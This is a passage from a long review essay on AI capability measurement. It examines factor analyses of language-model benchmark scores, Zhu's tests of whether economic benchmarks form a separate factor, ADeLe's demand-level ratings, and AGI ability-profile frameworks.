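which gives c = −σ²/4, an average correlation of −0.25. In general, it is −1/(K − 1) for K tests. *The Motivational Value Systems Questionnaire (MVSQ)* gives the same formula for questionnaires on which everyone's scores must add up to the same total. Krakauer's average of −0.24 is therefore what the arithmetic would produce even if no ability came at the expense of any other.

Brain-imaging researchers long disputed a very similar step, subtracting the whole brain's average signal from the signal at each location. Murphy and Fox, after years on opposite sides, settled part of the dispute in *Towards a consensus regarding global signal regression* (2017). They agreed that the subtraction forces some correlations to be negative but does not determine which ones. By the same reasoning, the trade-offs in Krakauer's data may be artefacts while the two clusters are real.

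Krakauer also compared the two middle periods to check whether the leftover correlations were stable. On four benchmarks, four of the six pairs kept the same sign, all negative. That much agreement is likely by chance, because with four benchmarks the subtraction forces the average correlation down to about −0.33. On five benchmarks, the leftover correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 to 0.13. Krakauer interprets this as the reasoning cluster breaking up, but with seven models the true value of the later correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8.

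### Removing the time trend

A more informative analysis removes the effect of release date. For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below it. Release date accounted for 47% of the variance on GSM8K and 72% on GPQA Diamond. After this adjustment, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77% on five benchmarks and from 93% to 81% on four. Every correlation stayed positive, with an average of 0.71 on the five-benchmark set, and parallel analysis still kept only one component.

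This is fairly good evidence for one dimension, because models that were ahead of their time on one benchmark tended to be ahead on the others too. But there are only 19 models, and removing a straight-line trend over time doesn't remove differences in size between models of the same date. Progress that speeds up or slows down on several benchmarks together would also leave some shared variation behind.

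The detrended scores also help test the clusters, because removing a time trend doesn't force any correlation to be negative. GSM8K and HumanEval still correlate most strongly, at 0.90, followed by MATH and GPQA Diamond at 0.86. The weakest pair is again GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, but at +0.47. So the clusters remain, but the relation between them is a weaker positive correlation rather than a trade-off.

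Krakauer notes that the detrended figure of 77% matches the share for April to September 2024, and concludes that this is the factor's current strength. But the detrended figure pools models from 2023 to 2025, so it can't show when a change happened. He also compares it with the 66% from Ilić and Gignac's bifactor model, but the comparable figure is their first component's share, about 75%.

### Tests near the ceiling

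The execution cluster consists of two fairly easy tests and the reasoning cluster of two hard ones, so a single ability could produce both clusters. Suppose four models, ordered from weakest to strongest, score 50%, 90%, 95% and 97% on an easy test and 5%, 10%, 40% and 80% on a hard one. Both tests rank the models identically, yet their scores correlate at only 0.66, because the easy test separates the weak models and the hard test separates the strong ones. Two easy tests would correlate more strongly with each other than with a hard test, so factor analysis would find two clusters.

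Random error matters more once all the models score close to the maximum. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score of 92% has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. If the true scores in a group of strong models also have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, half of the variance on the test is noise. A true correlation of 0.9 with a perfectly measured ability would then appear as

0.9 × √0.5 ≈ 0.64

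If an earlier group's true scores were spread widely around 60%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, the same relation would produce an observed correlation of about 0.87. The general factor would seem to weaken even though the abilities were as closely related as before.

This is a realistic worry for Krakauer's benchmarks. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the maximum reached so far and their scores are too close to tell apart. They give HumanEval as an example. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, the top five models score between 98.2% and 99.2%. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that leading models score above 90% on MMLU. Average scores on Krakauer's five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two middle periods, which is also when the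 first component's share fell.

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index,

S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. On this index, 29 of 60 benchmarks are highly saturated. The count is probably generous, because they calculate the standard error as if a test had only the square root of its actual number of questions, so 500 questions count as about 22. For MATH-500 the conclusion holds anyway. With all 500 questions, the margin of error on the gap is still about 1.4 points, larger than the gap of 1.0.

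Psychologists have faced the same problem with people. In 1927 Spearman proposed that mental tests correlate less strongly among more able people, and researchers still disagree about whether this is true. In *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021) simulated one set of test-takers with this effect and two without it. Of the two without it, one had too many easy tasks and the other had an uneven selection of people. In both, the tests' loadings still appeared to fall as ability rose, and with uneven selection they appeared to fall more than in the data with the real effect. Krakauer's later models may have both problems, because the tests had become easy for them and the data include only models whose developers still published scores on those tests. At least a dozen of the 39 models came out after September 2024, but only four have scores on all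 four benchmarks.

### What a fair test would need

To test whether the factor has weakened, a researcher would have to give the same tests under the same conditions to many models from each of two short periods. Detecting a fall in one correlation from 0.89 to 0.72 with 80% probability would take about 58 independent models per period, and versions of the same base model would not count as independent. Averaging over many pairs of tests would reduce the number needed somewhat.

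The tests also have to be hard enough that models don't score near the maximum in either period, which is difficult when the tests stay the same. Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated. Larger benchmarks and those written by experts were less prone to saturation. A large pool of questions ranging from easy to extremely hard would help most, because some questions would always separate the models.

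Correlations alone would still mislead if one group of models had a wider range of overall capability, so the researcher should also compare the variance specific to each test, on a scale that doesn't compress high scores. That variance should grow if developers are specialising, but if the models are only closer together in general ability, it should stay the same while the correlations fall.

Current leaderboards cover enough models to begin answering this question. In March 2026, Haznitrama and colleagues published a study in which a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests new models as they appear. That result counts against a collapse of the general factor after reasoning models arrived. It doesn't rule out a modest weakening, because nobody has divided those models by release date, and *One Capability or Many?* (2026),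 which uses a July 2026 snapshot from the same firm, finds that structural and predictive tests give conflicting results about economic benchmarks.

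## Economic benchmarks: a structural test and a predictive test disagree

Companies that buy AI models usually care more about paid work than about exam questions, so leaderboards now include benchmarks of office tasks and long computer jobs. These economic benchmarks are worth reporting separately only if they measure something general test scores miss. In *One Capability or Many?*, Louis Yiven Zhu of the University of Oxford checked this in two ways and got opposite answers.

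Both tests concern construct validity. In a structural test, researchers look for a factor that only the economic benchmarks share, beyond what they have in common with all the others. In a predictive test, researchers leave one benchmark out and check whether several factors predict it better than a single overall score does.

### Twelve benchmarks and four hypotheses

The data are a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. After dropping rows with many missing scores, Zhu had 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning effort, so the same model can appear more than once. The main results use only the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

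Four of the benchmarks are economic. The best known, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), draws its tasks from the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. On the leaderboard, a panel of AI judges compares the files that two models produce. Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of jobs done by typing commands into a computer. The model acts as a customer service agent for a bank in τ³-Banking and for a telecoms company in τ²-Bench. The other eight benchmarks cover science, factual knowledge, coding, long documents and instruction following.

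All pairs of benchmarks correlate positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlate almost as strongly with the academic ones as with each other.

Zhu fixed four hypotheses in advance, the second of which has two parts:

| Hypothesis | Bar set in advance | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One factor dominates | First factor holds over 50% of common variance | 74.5% | Supported |
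| 2a. That factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of its variance, and more than for any other factor | 50.5% | Supported |
| 2b. Adjusting for date weakens it | Its share falls by at least 15 points | 14.9 points | Not met |
| 3. Economic benchmarks form their own factor | After adjustment, parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load at 0.40 or more, and more strongly than on other factors | Only one factor kept | Not supported |
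| 4. Several factors predict economic scores better than one average | The gain's 95% interval excludes zero, and most of the four benchmarks favour the factors | 0.037 (0.019 to 0.055) | Supported |

Zhu's advance plan is an imperfect safeguard against tailoring the test to the scores. Zhu saved it 59 minutes before capturing the data and deposited it publicly only later. The leaderboard was already public, so the timestamps don't prove that Zhu didn't know the scores. Zhu acknowledges that the 15-point threshold came from misreading Kearns's adjustment for model size, but kept the threshold and reported that the result missed it.

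### One factor, and an unsteady percentage

The evidence for a dominant factor is strong. The first eigenvalue is 9.53 out of 12, so the first principal component accounts for 79.4% of the variance. The second eigenvalue is 0.91, which is below both the parallel analysis threshold of 1.57 and the Kaiser cutoff of 1, so both methods keep one factor.

The 74.5% figure is less solid. In a one-factor solution, that factor holds all the common variance by definition, so Zhu calculated the share from a three-factor solution that no rule had selected. The three factors held 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32 units of common variance. Yet the second eigenvalue is 0.91, so no independent dimension after the first can hold much more than 0.91 units. The second factor reached 2.34 because maximum likelihood estimation gives most influence to benchmarks with little unique variance, and so doesn't point the first factor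 in the direction of greatest shared variance. If it did, the first factor would hold at least about 83% of the common variance.

This direction is also unstable, as Zhu notes. The first factor's share rises to 94.5% with rank correlations, to 91.8% when Zhu stretches the scores near 0% and 100%, and to 90.2% with one row per model. All three results support a dominant factor, but a change of a few points in the share means little.

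### Adjusting for release date

Zhu removed the straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, as Krakauer did, and repeated the factor analysis on what was left. The adjustment changes the correlation between two benchmarks from r₁₂ to

(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

where r₁ and r₂ are the benchmarks' correlations with release date. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8 with each other and at 0.7 with date. The adjusted correlation is (0.80 − 0.49)/0.51, or about 0.61. If the two had nothing in common except the trend, they would correlate at only 0.49 before the adjustment and at zero after it.

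The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, a tenth of a point short of the 15-point fall the hypothesis required. The 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a loss of nearly half the factor's share, and the narrow miss is uninformative. With one row per model, as originally planned, the fall was 24.1 points and the hypothesis would have passed.

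For 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for date alone lowered the share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by 9.3. The smaller drop is more likely another sign that the share is unstable than a result of overlap between date and compute. Zhu proposes overlap because later models are also larger, but regressing each benchmark on both predictors removes at least as much variance as regressing it on date alone.

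### Whether the trend is a nuisance

Much of what the adjustment removes is real progress. Later models benefit from better data, algorithms and training. Laxer grading probably doesn't explain their higher scores, because one firm ran all the tests under a common procedure. Some of the rise may come from training on questions similar to those in the tests, and we can't use release date to separate that from a wider improvement in ability. The trend is most of what matters to someone deciding whether to replace last year's model.

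Like model size, the same trend is a confounder for anyone studying how abilities are related. Psychologists who test people of different ages at one time can likewise find correlations that reflect only age. Hofer, Flaherty and Hoffman, in *Cross-sectional analysis of time-dependent data*, call this "mean-induced association" and recommend analysing narrow age groups instead. AI researchers could similarly compare only models released within a few months of each other, as Zhu advises buyers to do, but with 96 configurations, each group would be very small. Adjusting for release date is a weaker substitute because, as with Krakauer's detrended scores, it doesn't remove size differences among models released at the same time.

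### An economic factor that no rule selected

After the date adjustment, parallel analysis still kept one factor, which settled the third hypothesis. Zhu also looked at a three-factor solution as an exploration. There, all four economic benchmarks load mainly on the same factor: Terminal-Bench v2.1 at 1.01, GDPval at 0.84, τ³-Banking at 0.54 and τ²-Bench at 0.50. (Loadings above 1 are possible when factors correlate.)

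Two of the other eight benchmarks also load mainly on this factor, and more strongly than either customer service test does. They are Terminal-Bench Hard (0.82), which was classed as economic in the original plan, and AA-Omniscience (0.69), which tests factual knowledge and penalizes made-up answers. The factor is hard to describe as economic because AA-Omniscience measures factual recall.

Overlap between tests could also produce part of this pattern. Three weeks before the snapshot, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Terminal-Bench Hard with Terminal-Bench 2.1 in its overall index, and τ²-Bench with τ³-Banking. Zhu's twelve benchmarks include both versions of each. *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion* (Braeken and van Assen, 2017) warns about "bloated specifics", factors that appear only because some tests overlap artificially, for example through similar wording. The two versions of Terminal-Bench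 could easily produce such a factor.

The loadings are also imprecise, and the interval for τ²-Bench runs from 0.10 to 0.78. The structural evidence for a separate economic ability is therefore weak, even if one accepts three factors.

### Predicting a benchmark from the others

The predictive test works as follows, taking GDPval as the benchmark to predict:

1. Remove the GDPval column, which leaves eleven benchmarks.
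2. Divide the 96 configurations at random into five groups. Set one group aside and train on the other four, about 77 configurations.
3. Estimate three factors from the training configurations alone, and use the resulting weights to calculate factor scores for the group set aside.
4. Fit two regressions on the training configurations, one predicting GDPval from the three factor scores and the other from the plain average of the eleven benchmarks.
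5. Predict GDPval for the group set aside and record the squared errors. Repeat until every group has been set aside once.

If Zhu had estimated the factors once from all 96 configurations, rather than afresh each time, the scores of the configurations set aside would have influenced the weights used to predict those scores.

The average alone explained 77% of the variance in the economic benchmarks, and the three factors explained 81%. Scores are standardised to a variance of one, so the squared error fell from 0.229 to 0.192, a reduction of 0.037, or about a sixth. The reduction was 0.026 for GDPval, 0.028 for Terminal-Bench v2.1, 0.056 for τ³-Banking and 0.038 for τ²-Bench, but the interval for τ²-Bench includes zero.

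Near-duplicate configurations don't explain the result. With one row for each of 89 models, the gain was 0.038, with almost the same interval. But related models from the same developer can still fall on both sides of the split, which makes prediction easier than it would be for a new developer's model.

The three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better than the average did, by 0.048. So what the extra factors capture isn't specific to economic work.

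### The reversal with tree-based methods

These results come from ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its weights to avoid overfitting. Another linear method, elastic net, gave nearly the same gain. Zhu also tried random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees. Each tree groups the models by applying cut-offs to one score at a time. With these methods, the factors did much worse than the average, by 0.23 and 0.18.

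The way Zhu scored the factors probably explains much of this. The three factors are strongly correlated, and the scoring formula largely removes from each one what it shares with the other two. A linear method can recover a model's overall level by adding the three scores in the right proportions. A tree has to approximate that sum with many cut-offs, and 77 configurations are too few to do it well. The same scoring would also explain why the first factor alone accounts for only 11% of the variance in economic scores, when a good measure of general capability should do about as well as the average.

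If this explanation is right, the reversal reflects the form of the inputs more than the number of abilities. A fairer comparison would give the tree-based methods both the average and the factors. So far, using several factors has an advantage only with linear methods, although those methods also had the lowest errors.

### Why a second dimension can fail one test and pass the other

A made-up example shows how the structural and predictive results can both be correct. Suppose twelve benchmarks fall into two groups of six. Benchmarks in the same group correlate at 0.844, and benchmarks in different groups at 0.718. This corresponds to two abilities that correlate at 0.85. By a formula that Braeken and van Assen give for such cases, the two largest eigenvalues are

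λ₁ = 1 + 5(0.844) + 6(0.718) = 9.53

λ₂ = 1 + 5(0.844) − 6(0.718) = 0.91

These are the same as the first two eigenvalues in Zhu's data. Two abilities exist here, yet parallel analysis would keep only one factor. More data wouldn't help, because the eigenvalues of random data all approach 1 as the sample grows, and 0.91 is below 1. Zhu attributes the disagreement partly to the small sample, but a second ability this strongly correlated with the first could fail the structural test at any sample size.

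When one benchmark is predicted from the other eleven, their overall average explains 76% of its variance. Separate averages for the two groups explain 82%, because the benchmark correlates more strongly with its own group. This reduces the squared error by about 0.06, slightly more than the reduction Zhu found with three factors. The second ability therefore improves predictions even though it is too small to have an eigenvalue above 1.

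As in Ilić and Gignac's data, a strong first factor leaves little variance for a second. Braeken and van Assen therefore lower the threshold for later eigenvalues according to how much variance remains. In Zhu's data, their formula would set the threshold for the second eigenvalue at about 0.41, well below the actual value of 0.91. But they also require every factor they keep to have an eigenvalue above 1, because the formula alone keeps too many trivial factors. In one of their examples, it would keep fourteen when only four exist. With that requirement, their rule also keeps one factor in Zhu's data.

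The number of factors therefore depends partly on the researcher's purpose. *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (Preacher, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the number that best approximates the real structure from the number that generalizes best to new samples, and shows that the two can differ. *Estimating the Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2024) describes a method that chooses the number by prediction error on new data. In simulations, this method did slightly better than parallel analysis. Zhu has released the snapshot, so anyone could apply the method to it.

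### What else could produce the gain

Better predictions don't prove a second ability, because the plain average is not the best single score. It weights all eleven benchmarks equally, even if some reflect general capability much better than others. Suppose two benchmarks load on a single ability at 0.95 and 0.60. Their average correlates with the ability at 0.87, while the best weighted sum correlates at 0.95. Some of the 0.037 improvement could come from better weights. A one-factor model would have been the right comparison, but Zhu tested only the first factor of the three-factor solution, with its strange 11%.

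The gain rose with the number of factors, which is some evidence against this explanation. It was 0.021 with two factors, 0.037 with three, 0.058 with four and 0.059 with five. If there were only one ability, four factors shouldn't predict so much better than two. These benchmarks probably share more than one dimension, and the result doesn't depend on the choice of three factors.

However, that extra structure may be narrow. Zhu's predictors for Terminal-Bench v2.1 included Terminal-Bench Hard, and those for τ³-Banking included τ²-Bench. Additional factors can capture these pairings, while an average of eleven benchmarks dilutes them. Zhu says that withholding all four economic benchmarks at once would be a sharper test, but did not run it. That test should also withhold Terminal-Bench Hard.

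The predictive test also misses any new benchmark that measures an ability unrelated to everything else on the leaderboard. Neither the average nor the factors could predict its scores, so the gain would be zero and it would fail the test, even though it was the most distinctive benchmark in the set. Zhu recognises that such a benchmark needs an outside criterion, such as performance on real jobs.

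The closest related study, *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan et al., 2026), built benchmarks for particular occupations and checked them against GDPval scores for the same occupations. The average rank correlation was 0.67, and the occupational benchmarks matched or beat general ones in most comparisons. This suggests that tests designed around a job add some information, but the study covered only ten models, and GDPval is itself a benchmark.

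### One leaderboard on one day

The 96 configurations are those on which Artificial Analysis had run every economic benchmark, so they are not a representative sample of models. The benchmarks have also changed since the snapshot. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to new grading models and a newer version of τ³-Banking, which raised scores slightly but left the rankings largely the same. By November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, none of the four economic benchmarks was still in the firm's main index in the form that Zhu analysed. Terminal-Bench had moved to version 4.0, and the index had new tests of office work, including projects spanning several weeks and tasks involving several business apps.

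Repeating the analysis on the new index would be a demanding check. If several factors still predicted scores better than one, overlap between the old and new versions of Terminal-Bench and of the customer service tests could no longer explain the result.

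## Describing a model by a profile of abilities

The studies so far infer dimensions from correlations between models' scores, so the number of dimensions changes with the models and tests included. A researcher can avoid this by naming the abilities first and then measuring each model on every one. The result is a profile of each model, which might be strong in mathematics, average in vision and poor in memory. But a profile with many entries doesn't show that models differ in many independent ways, because models that score higher on one ability may also score higher on the others.

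### Rating what a question demands

The most developed scheme of this kind is ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) start by rating questions on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds. Five cover fields of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it, both of which can make it harder without requiring more skill. A 19th number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

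Ratings run from 0 to 5 or more, and each level should be about ten times as demanding as the one below. A random group of 1,000 people would nearly always include someone who can answer a level-3 question, while a group of 100 might not. Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated this rule of thumb on people.

Take a typical arithmetic word problem from GSM8K. GPT-4o reads the written rubric for each scale and rates the problem 2 for quantitative reasoning, 1 for logical reasoning, 0 for inductive reasoning and low on the rest. To predict whether some other model will solve it, the researchers need that model's ability on the same scales. They get this from its answers to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, all rated in the same way:

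1. For each scale, they keep only the questions on which no other scale has a higher rating. A question rated 3 for quantitative reasoning and 4 for logic counts towards logic but not towards quantitative reasoning.
2. They calculate the share of these questions that the model answers correctly at each level, and fit a falling S-shaped curve.
3. The model's ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%.

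DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 on the three reasoning scales, far above what the word problem demands. It solved 90.5% of GSM8K. The harder problems in OlymMATH, an Olympiad-level set, typically demand about 4 on these scales and sometimes 5, and the model solved only 13.3% of them. Each ability on its own suggests roughly even odds, but the model probably did much worse because it had to meet all three demands at once. If the demands were independent and the model had a 50% chance of meeting each, it would meet all three 12.5% of the time.

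The main advantage of an ability over an average score is that it doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the level-5 questions many times would bring its average below 40%, but its success rate at each level would stay the same, and its ability would still be 4.3. Adding other models doesn't change a model's ability either, though it can change the model's position on Epoch's index.

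GPT-4o's ratings seem fairly reliable. Five of the researchers rated samples of questions by hand, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

### Predicting success on new tasks

To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models. Each predictor uses a question's 19 ratings to estimate the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compared these predictors with two kinds that use the text of the question: a fine-tuned language model and a simpler predictor that averages numerical representations of the words. The table shows the AUC values from the paper's 2025 preprint, where guessing would give 0.5. The averages across models give more weight to stronger models.

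| What the predictor faces | Ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Averaged words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings do about as well as the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks and better on unfamiliar ones. Once the questions have ratings, training takes about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with about 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned model.

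Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, reports that predictions for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B are about 88% accurate on new tasks. This figure appears to be the AUC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. On new tasks the AUC was 0.85 and 0.84, and an AUC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are right.

The predictions were less accurate for reasoning models. On new benchmarks, the AUC was 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, the strongest model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of questions hard enough to make such models fail. Few questions reach level 5, and the scale has no higher levels, so any ability estimate above 5 is an extrapolation.

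It isn't clear how many scales good prediction requires. According to the preprint, six scales predict about as well as the full set, but according to the published paper, none of the subsets or rival taxonomies tested did nearly as well. The ADeLe Team writes in its technical blog that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little, as long as predictive models then select the useful dimensions.

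Even if all 18 ratings were necessary to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, models might still differ along only one dimension. Predicting whether a porter can lift a suitcase may require knowing its length, width, depth and contents, even if porters differ only in strength. Similarly, a question's difficulty may have many sources, but the order of difficulty may be the same for every model, and models may differ only in the hardest questions they can answer. ADeLe's predictor learns from a model's answers to thousands of other questions, not from its 18 ability scores, so the predictor's accuracy supports the ratings of questions much more than the profiles of models.

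### Knowledge follows size, reasoning follows training

The profiles provide better evidence that models differ in more than one way. Scores on the knowledge scales depend mostly on model size. Reasoning models do clearly better than ordinary models at quantitative and logical reasoning, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at modelling other minds. These gains appear even in a model with 7 billion parameters. A small reasoning model can therefore score higher than a larger ordinary model on reasoning but lower on knowledge, which one dimension can't represent. This fits Hardy and colleagues' finding that size and tuning affect different factors.

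Differences between developers could account for part of the gap between reasoning and ordinary models, because the 15 models come from only three families, and all of the Llama models are ordinary while all of the DeepSeek models are reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues also let reasoning models write up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) per answer and other models only 2,000. Some of the advantage may come from this higher limit, although reasoning training partly teaches models to use the extra length well. The result on other minds rests on only about 300 questions.

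ADeLe was still at version 1.0 on its project page in May 2026. Other researchers have begun to use its ratings for different purposes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), for example, uses them in measuring propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

### Ten human abilities and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which combines Carroll's hierarchy with an older theory of fluid and crystallised intelligence. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. The last column below shows an invented model for comparison.

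| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 0 |
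| Speed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **57** |

GPT-5 and the invented model both score 57, but they would suit quite different jobs. GPT-5 can see and hear to some extent but can't permanently learn anything from its experience. The invented model can't see or hear, but it remembers everything it needs to.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to this averaging because great strength in one area can hide the complete absence of another. The objection applies to reading GPT-5's score of 57 as more than halfway to AGI, but not to the definition of AGI, since a total of 100 requires full marks on every ability. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them would overcorrect, because a single zero would give both models a total of zero.

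The total also depends on how finely the list divides each ability. Hendrycks and colleagues count the storage and retrieval of long-term memories as separate abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out an earlier version of the theory, which treats them as one. If Hendrycks and colleagues combined the two and used their average score, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to 61, and GPT-4's would rise by less than a point.

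That paper then leaves out vision and hearing and reduces the rest of the ten abilities to two dimensions. It bases this reduction on theoretical argument, not on models' scores, so the reduction isn't evidence that models differ along two dimensions.

One benefit of using a list from human psychology is that it is fixed in advance, so a developer can't pass the test by choosing the areas in which its model excels (*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, 2026). But the paper also notes that breadth here means covering ten areas rather than coping with new conditions.

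The list is also limited because it comes largely from factor analyses of people. Abilities that are separate in people may not be separate in models, as Ilić and Gignac found when they tried to fit a hierarchy of human abilities to language models.

The two published profiles are now mostly of historical interest. In August 2026, the project's website, the Center for AI Safety's *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Updating the profiles takes some work because Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks for people to assess by hand rather than an automatic test.

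### From Levels of AGI to ten faculties

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented *Levels of AGI*, which instead grades a system on both how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. The five performance levels are Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso and Superhuman. Zhou and colleagues note in the supplement to their paper that these levels correspond to percentiles of human performance.

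Separating performance from generality avoids treating a brilliant chess program as a general intelligence. It is still difficult to assign a single level to a general system with uneven abilities. If a system beats 99% of people on seven tasks but only 20% on three others, a rule based on most tasks places it near the top, while a rule based on every task places it near the bottom.

A later DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), replaces the single level with a profile of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

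Under the proposed procedure, evaluators would test a system and a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education on the same private tasks for each of the ten faculties, then report the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty. They would not combine these percentages into a total. The framework instead emphasizes the system's weakest faculty, on the hypothesis that a serious weakness in any faculty will stop the system from doing some things most people can do.

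The published profiles describe hypothetical systems. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce, so in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public competition to build them.

Percentiles also make the shape of a profile depend on how much people differ on each task. Suppose people on average recognise everyday objects 98% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and solve 50% of a set of mathematics problems, with a standard deviation of 20 points. A system that scores 95% on objects and 40% on mathematics would be at about the 0.1th percentile for objects and the 31st for mathematics. Its profile would show a severe weakness in object recognition, even though it recognises 95% of objects correctly. Percentiles are reasonable for finding what nearly everyone does better than the system, but they make the gaps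 between faculties hard to interpret.

### A jagged profile can have one main dimension

Researchers often call models "jagged", meaning that they are much better at some tasks than at others that people find similarly difficult. The ADeLe Team argues that this is inconsistent with models having only one to three underlying capabilities. But the two are compatible if "underlying capabilities" means the components that account for most of the differences between models.

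Suppose a model's ability on each of 18 scales is the sum of a general level and a part specific to that scale. The general level varies between models with a standard deviation of 1.2, and each specific part with a standard deviation of 0.4. Any two scales then correlate across models at

1.2² / (1.2² + 0.4²) = 0.90

and the first principal component accounts for about 91% of the variance. Yet in a typical model, the best and worst abilities are still about 1.5 levels apart. On ADeLe's scales, that is roughly the gap between a question that one person in 100 can answer and one that only one in 3,000 can. A plot of this model's profile would look very jagged, although one number describes most of how it differs from other models. Someone who wants to rank models can mostly rely on that number, but someone who needs a particular ability can't.

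In ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues count two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably require a lot of one and little of the other, however closely the two correlate across models. The scales were therefore not meant to settle how many dimensions models have. In support of treating the abilities as distinct, Zhou and colleagues report mostly low or moderate correlations between scales, but these are correlations between the demands of questions. The number of dimensions models have depends on whether models that are better on one scale are also better on the others. According to Microsoft, newer models generally outperform older ones, though not on every ability, which suggests a substantial general component.

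The scoring method may also inflate the correlations between abilities. If a question is rated 4 for both logic and quantitative reasoning, and no higher on any other scale, it counts towards both scores, so one wrong answer lowers both. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on how demands correlate in their set of questions. A fair test would use separate questions for each scale and many more models, and apply factor analysis to the ability scores. Fifteen models are too few, because even random scores on 18 scales would give a first component that explains about a fifth of the variance.

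Profiles can show an ability that all the tested models lack, which factor analysis can't. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, the most obvious gap in both profiles, but a factor analysis would have to leave that ability out. Zhou and colleagues give a similar reason for keeping scales that don't yet separate models. Their reasoning scales may have revealed little about models from 2024 or earlier, but became informative once reasoning models arrived.

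ADeLe's ratings may also explain why benchmarks correlate. Zhou and colleagues call a benchmark sensitive to an ability if its questions have an average rating of at least 2 on that scale and a standard deviation of at least 1. In nine of 14 benchmarks, none of the abilities the designers claimed to measure met this standard. MedCalcBench, for example, is a test of medical calculation, but it was sensitive only to the ability to search through text for the right details. The standard is strict, since a logic test whose questions were all equally hard would fail it. Still, if benchmarks on different subjects share so many demands, their scores will correlate even without a general ability, as in Thomson's model of overlapping bonds.

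### Generality without a hidden ability

Dhar and colleagues propose measuring how widely and reliably a model performs instead of searching for underlying abilities. They argue that "intelligence" has no agreed definition and that tests of it are poor guides to usefulness. For instance, models that do better on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't always do better in human preference rankings or on ordinary tasks such as coding. This shows that the puzzles are an imperfect guide, but it doesn't rule out a general factor, which only requires that scores be correlated, not that every test rank models in the same order.

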